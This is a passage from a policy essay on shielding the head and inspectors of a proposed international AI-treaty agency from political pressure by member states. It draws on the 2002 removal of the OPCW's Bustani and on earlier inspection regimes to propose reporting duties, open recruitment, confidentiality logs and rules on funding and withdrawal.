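The United States privately asked Brazil to recall Bustani. In a speech published by the OPCW, Bustani later told the Conference that this approach was a flagrant violation of the Convention. The Convention's text is less clear. It forbids members to influence the Director-General in his duties, but it does not mention requests to his government or require anyone to report them.

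A home government may have a lot to lose by refusing another country's request to put pressure on the head. That country may be its main ally or export market, and a dispute over an official in The Hague will seem small by comparison. The home government can press the head through a promised ambassadorship, a state pension or relatives who work for the government. Resigning permanently from national service removes only the prospect of an ambassadorship.

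An AI treaty could require any government asked to recall, replace or restrain the head to report the request to all members within 14 days. Governments that make or join such a request would have the same duty, as would the head on learning of it. Four other governments reportedly joined the American approach to Brazil in 2002, so under this rule, keeping it secret would have required six governments to break the treaty, and any of them could have been caught.

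The Convention contains no such duty, so it offers no evidence of how one would work. The duty would probably help most when the home government wants to resist, as Brazil did, because that government could cite a legal obligation to publish the request. A government that meant to comply would say nothing, so the duty should also cover the agency's staff, with protection for anyone who reports an approach in good faith.

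Governments can also pressure a head directly, as the United States did when it sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. The host country should agree in advance to protect the head's bank account and residence from foreign sanctions. It may find this hard to do, because banks that do business in dollars tend to obey American sanctions even outside the United States.

### Senior posts and inspection reports

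A state may not need to replace the head if it can place its own people in posts below the head. Bustani told the Conference that he had refused to defer to "those individuals who some Member States want to be in charge". He also said he had to resist political pressure when he chose his first team.

The usual remedy is open recruitment, in which posts are advertised and a panel ranks candidates on merit. Written principles alone have not achieved much. The UN General Assembly declared in the early 1990s that no country should have a monopoly on a senior post, yet French nationals have headed UN peacekeeping one after another since 1997. An AI agency could go further and bar anyone from directly succeeding a compatriot as head of inspections, finance or security. This rule would sometimes exclude the best candidate, especially if most of the experts came from two countries.

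Inspection reports need protection because they contain trade secrets and show a government how much inspectors know. The OPCW has a confidentiality policy and a commission that meets every year. Its deputy head called the policy essential because inspections are so intrusive (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025). In 2024 the OPCW moved its most sensitive information to a new secure system and tightened control over administrators' access.

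Rules that keep inspection reports confidential give a head a lawful reason to refuse requests for them. By his own account, Bustani successfully resisted a member that wanted a copy of every inspection report. The MIRI draft would remove this protection against the two most powerful members, because it sends them everything the inspectors learn. If an AI treaty keeps reports confidential, the agency should log every request for one and show the log to the whole Council, so that a government cannot quietly press the same official repeatedly.

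### Other people's intelligence and equipment

Inspectors often need governments to tell them where to look. In the 1990s the UN commission that inspected Iraq relied on governments for intelligence and for staff on loan. Reports in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq badly damaged the commission's reputation. Its successor under Hans Blix employed its inspectors as UN staff, and Blix insisted that governments should give intelligence to the inspectors but not receive any from them.

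An agency must also be able to check the information governments give it. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that documents the United States had supplied about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Checking them did not prevent the Iraq war, but it kept the agency from endorsing a false accusation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send away for testing, so that no result depends on a single laboratory. An AI agency could likewise have two teams in different countries examine a disputed training run. The agency should buy satellite images from several suppliers and own enough computers, preferably located outside the United States and China, to test models itself. A government that could switch off the agency's computers or refuse to repair its monitoring devices would have another way to put pressure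 on the head.

Having its own equipment costs the agency money, and the best AI chips come from very few companies. The agency could keep enough spare parts for two years, to match its cash reserve, but chips age quickly, so it would have to replace them regularly.

### What if the leading AI power threatens to leave?

For an AI agency, losing money may be a smaller problem than losing members. Very few countries have enough computing capacity to train the most advanced AI systems, and the United States has the most. A treaty that limits training therefore depends on these countries' membership much more than the chemical weapons ban depends on that of any single country.

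If the United States had left the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2002, its large stockpile would have escaped inspection, but inspectors could have continued their work in 144 other countries. If it left a treaty limiting AI training, much of the world's capacity for training advanced systems would be outside the treaty, and China would have little reason to keep limiting its own training. The agency could still pay its inspectors from a full reserve, but they would be visiting places where nobody could train the most dangerous systems. The other members might well agree to remove a Director-General to keep the United States in the treaty.

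But a government that carries out its threat to leave also frees its rival from the limits, which is a lot to give up to remove one official. The other members can make leaving slower and less attractive by requiring a long notice period, with inspections continuing until it ends. The MIRI draft also requires a departing member to give up its large clusters of chips, although it is hard to see who would make the United States do so.

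Smaller countries have some leverage. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Netherlands, and much of the production is in Taiwan. Members could agree in advance to stop supplying any country that leaves. This would work better against China than against the United States, because the chip industry also depends on American technology and Taiwan relies on the United States for its security.

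### What may large contributors fairly expect?

The leading powers may insist on some influence over the agency before they join the treaty, because they would pay most of the costs and accept the most intrusive inspections, and their companies would give up the most. An agency they could not influence might never be created, or might have to operate without them. Large contributors can also be right about money, as Britain and others were when they complained about the OPCW's finances in 2001. A head with a guaranteed income and secure tenure would have less reason to listen to such complaints.

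This is a good argument for giving these powers reserved seats on the Council and a strong say over the budget and the rules. It does not justify letting one of them make its payment depend on who the head is or what an inspector has found. The other members accept limits on their own AI development because they expect honest reports about the leading powers. They would have much less reason to accept those limits if the leading powers could use their payments to change the reports.

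The treaty could make this exchange explicit. Large contributors would receive full audits and could vote to cut the next budget, with a year's notice, but could not withhold money they already owed. A parliament that distrusted the agency could then reduce its spending openly, but a government angry about a particular inspection would still have to pay for the inspectors until the following year.
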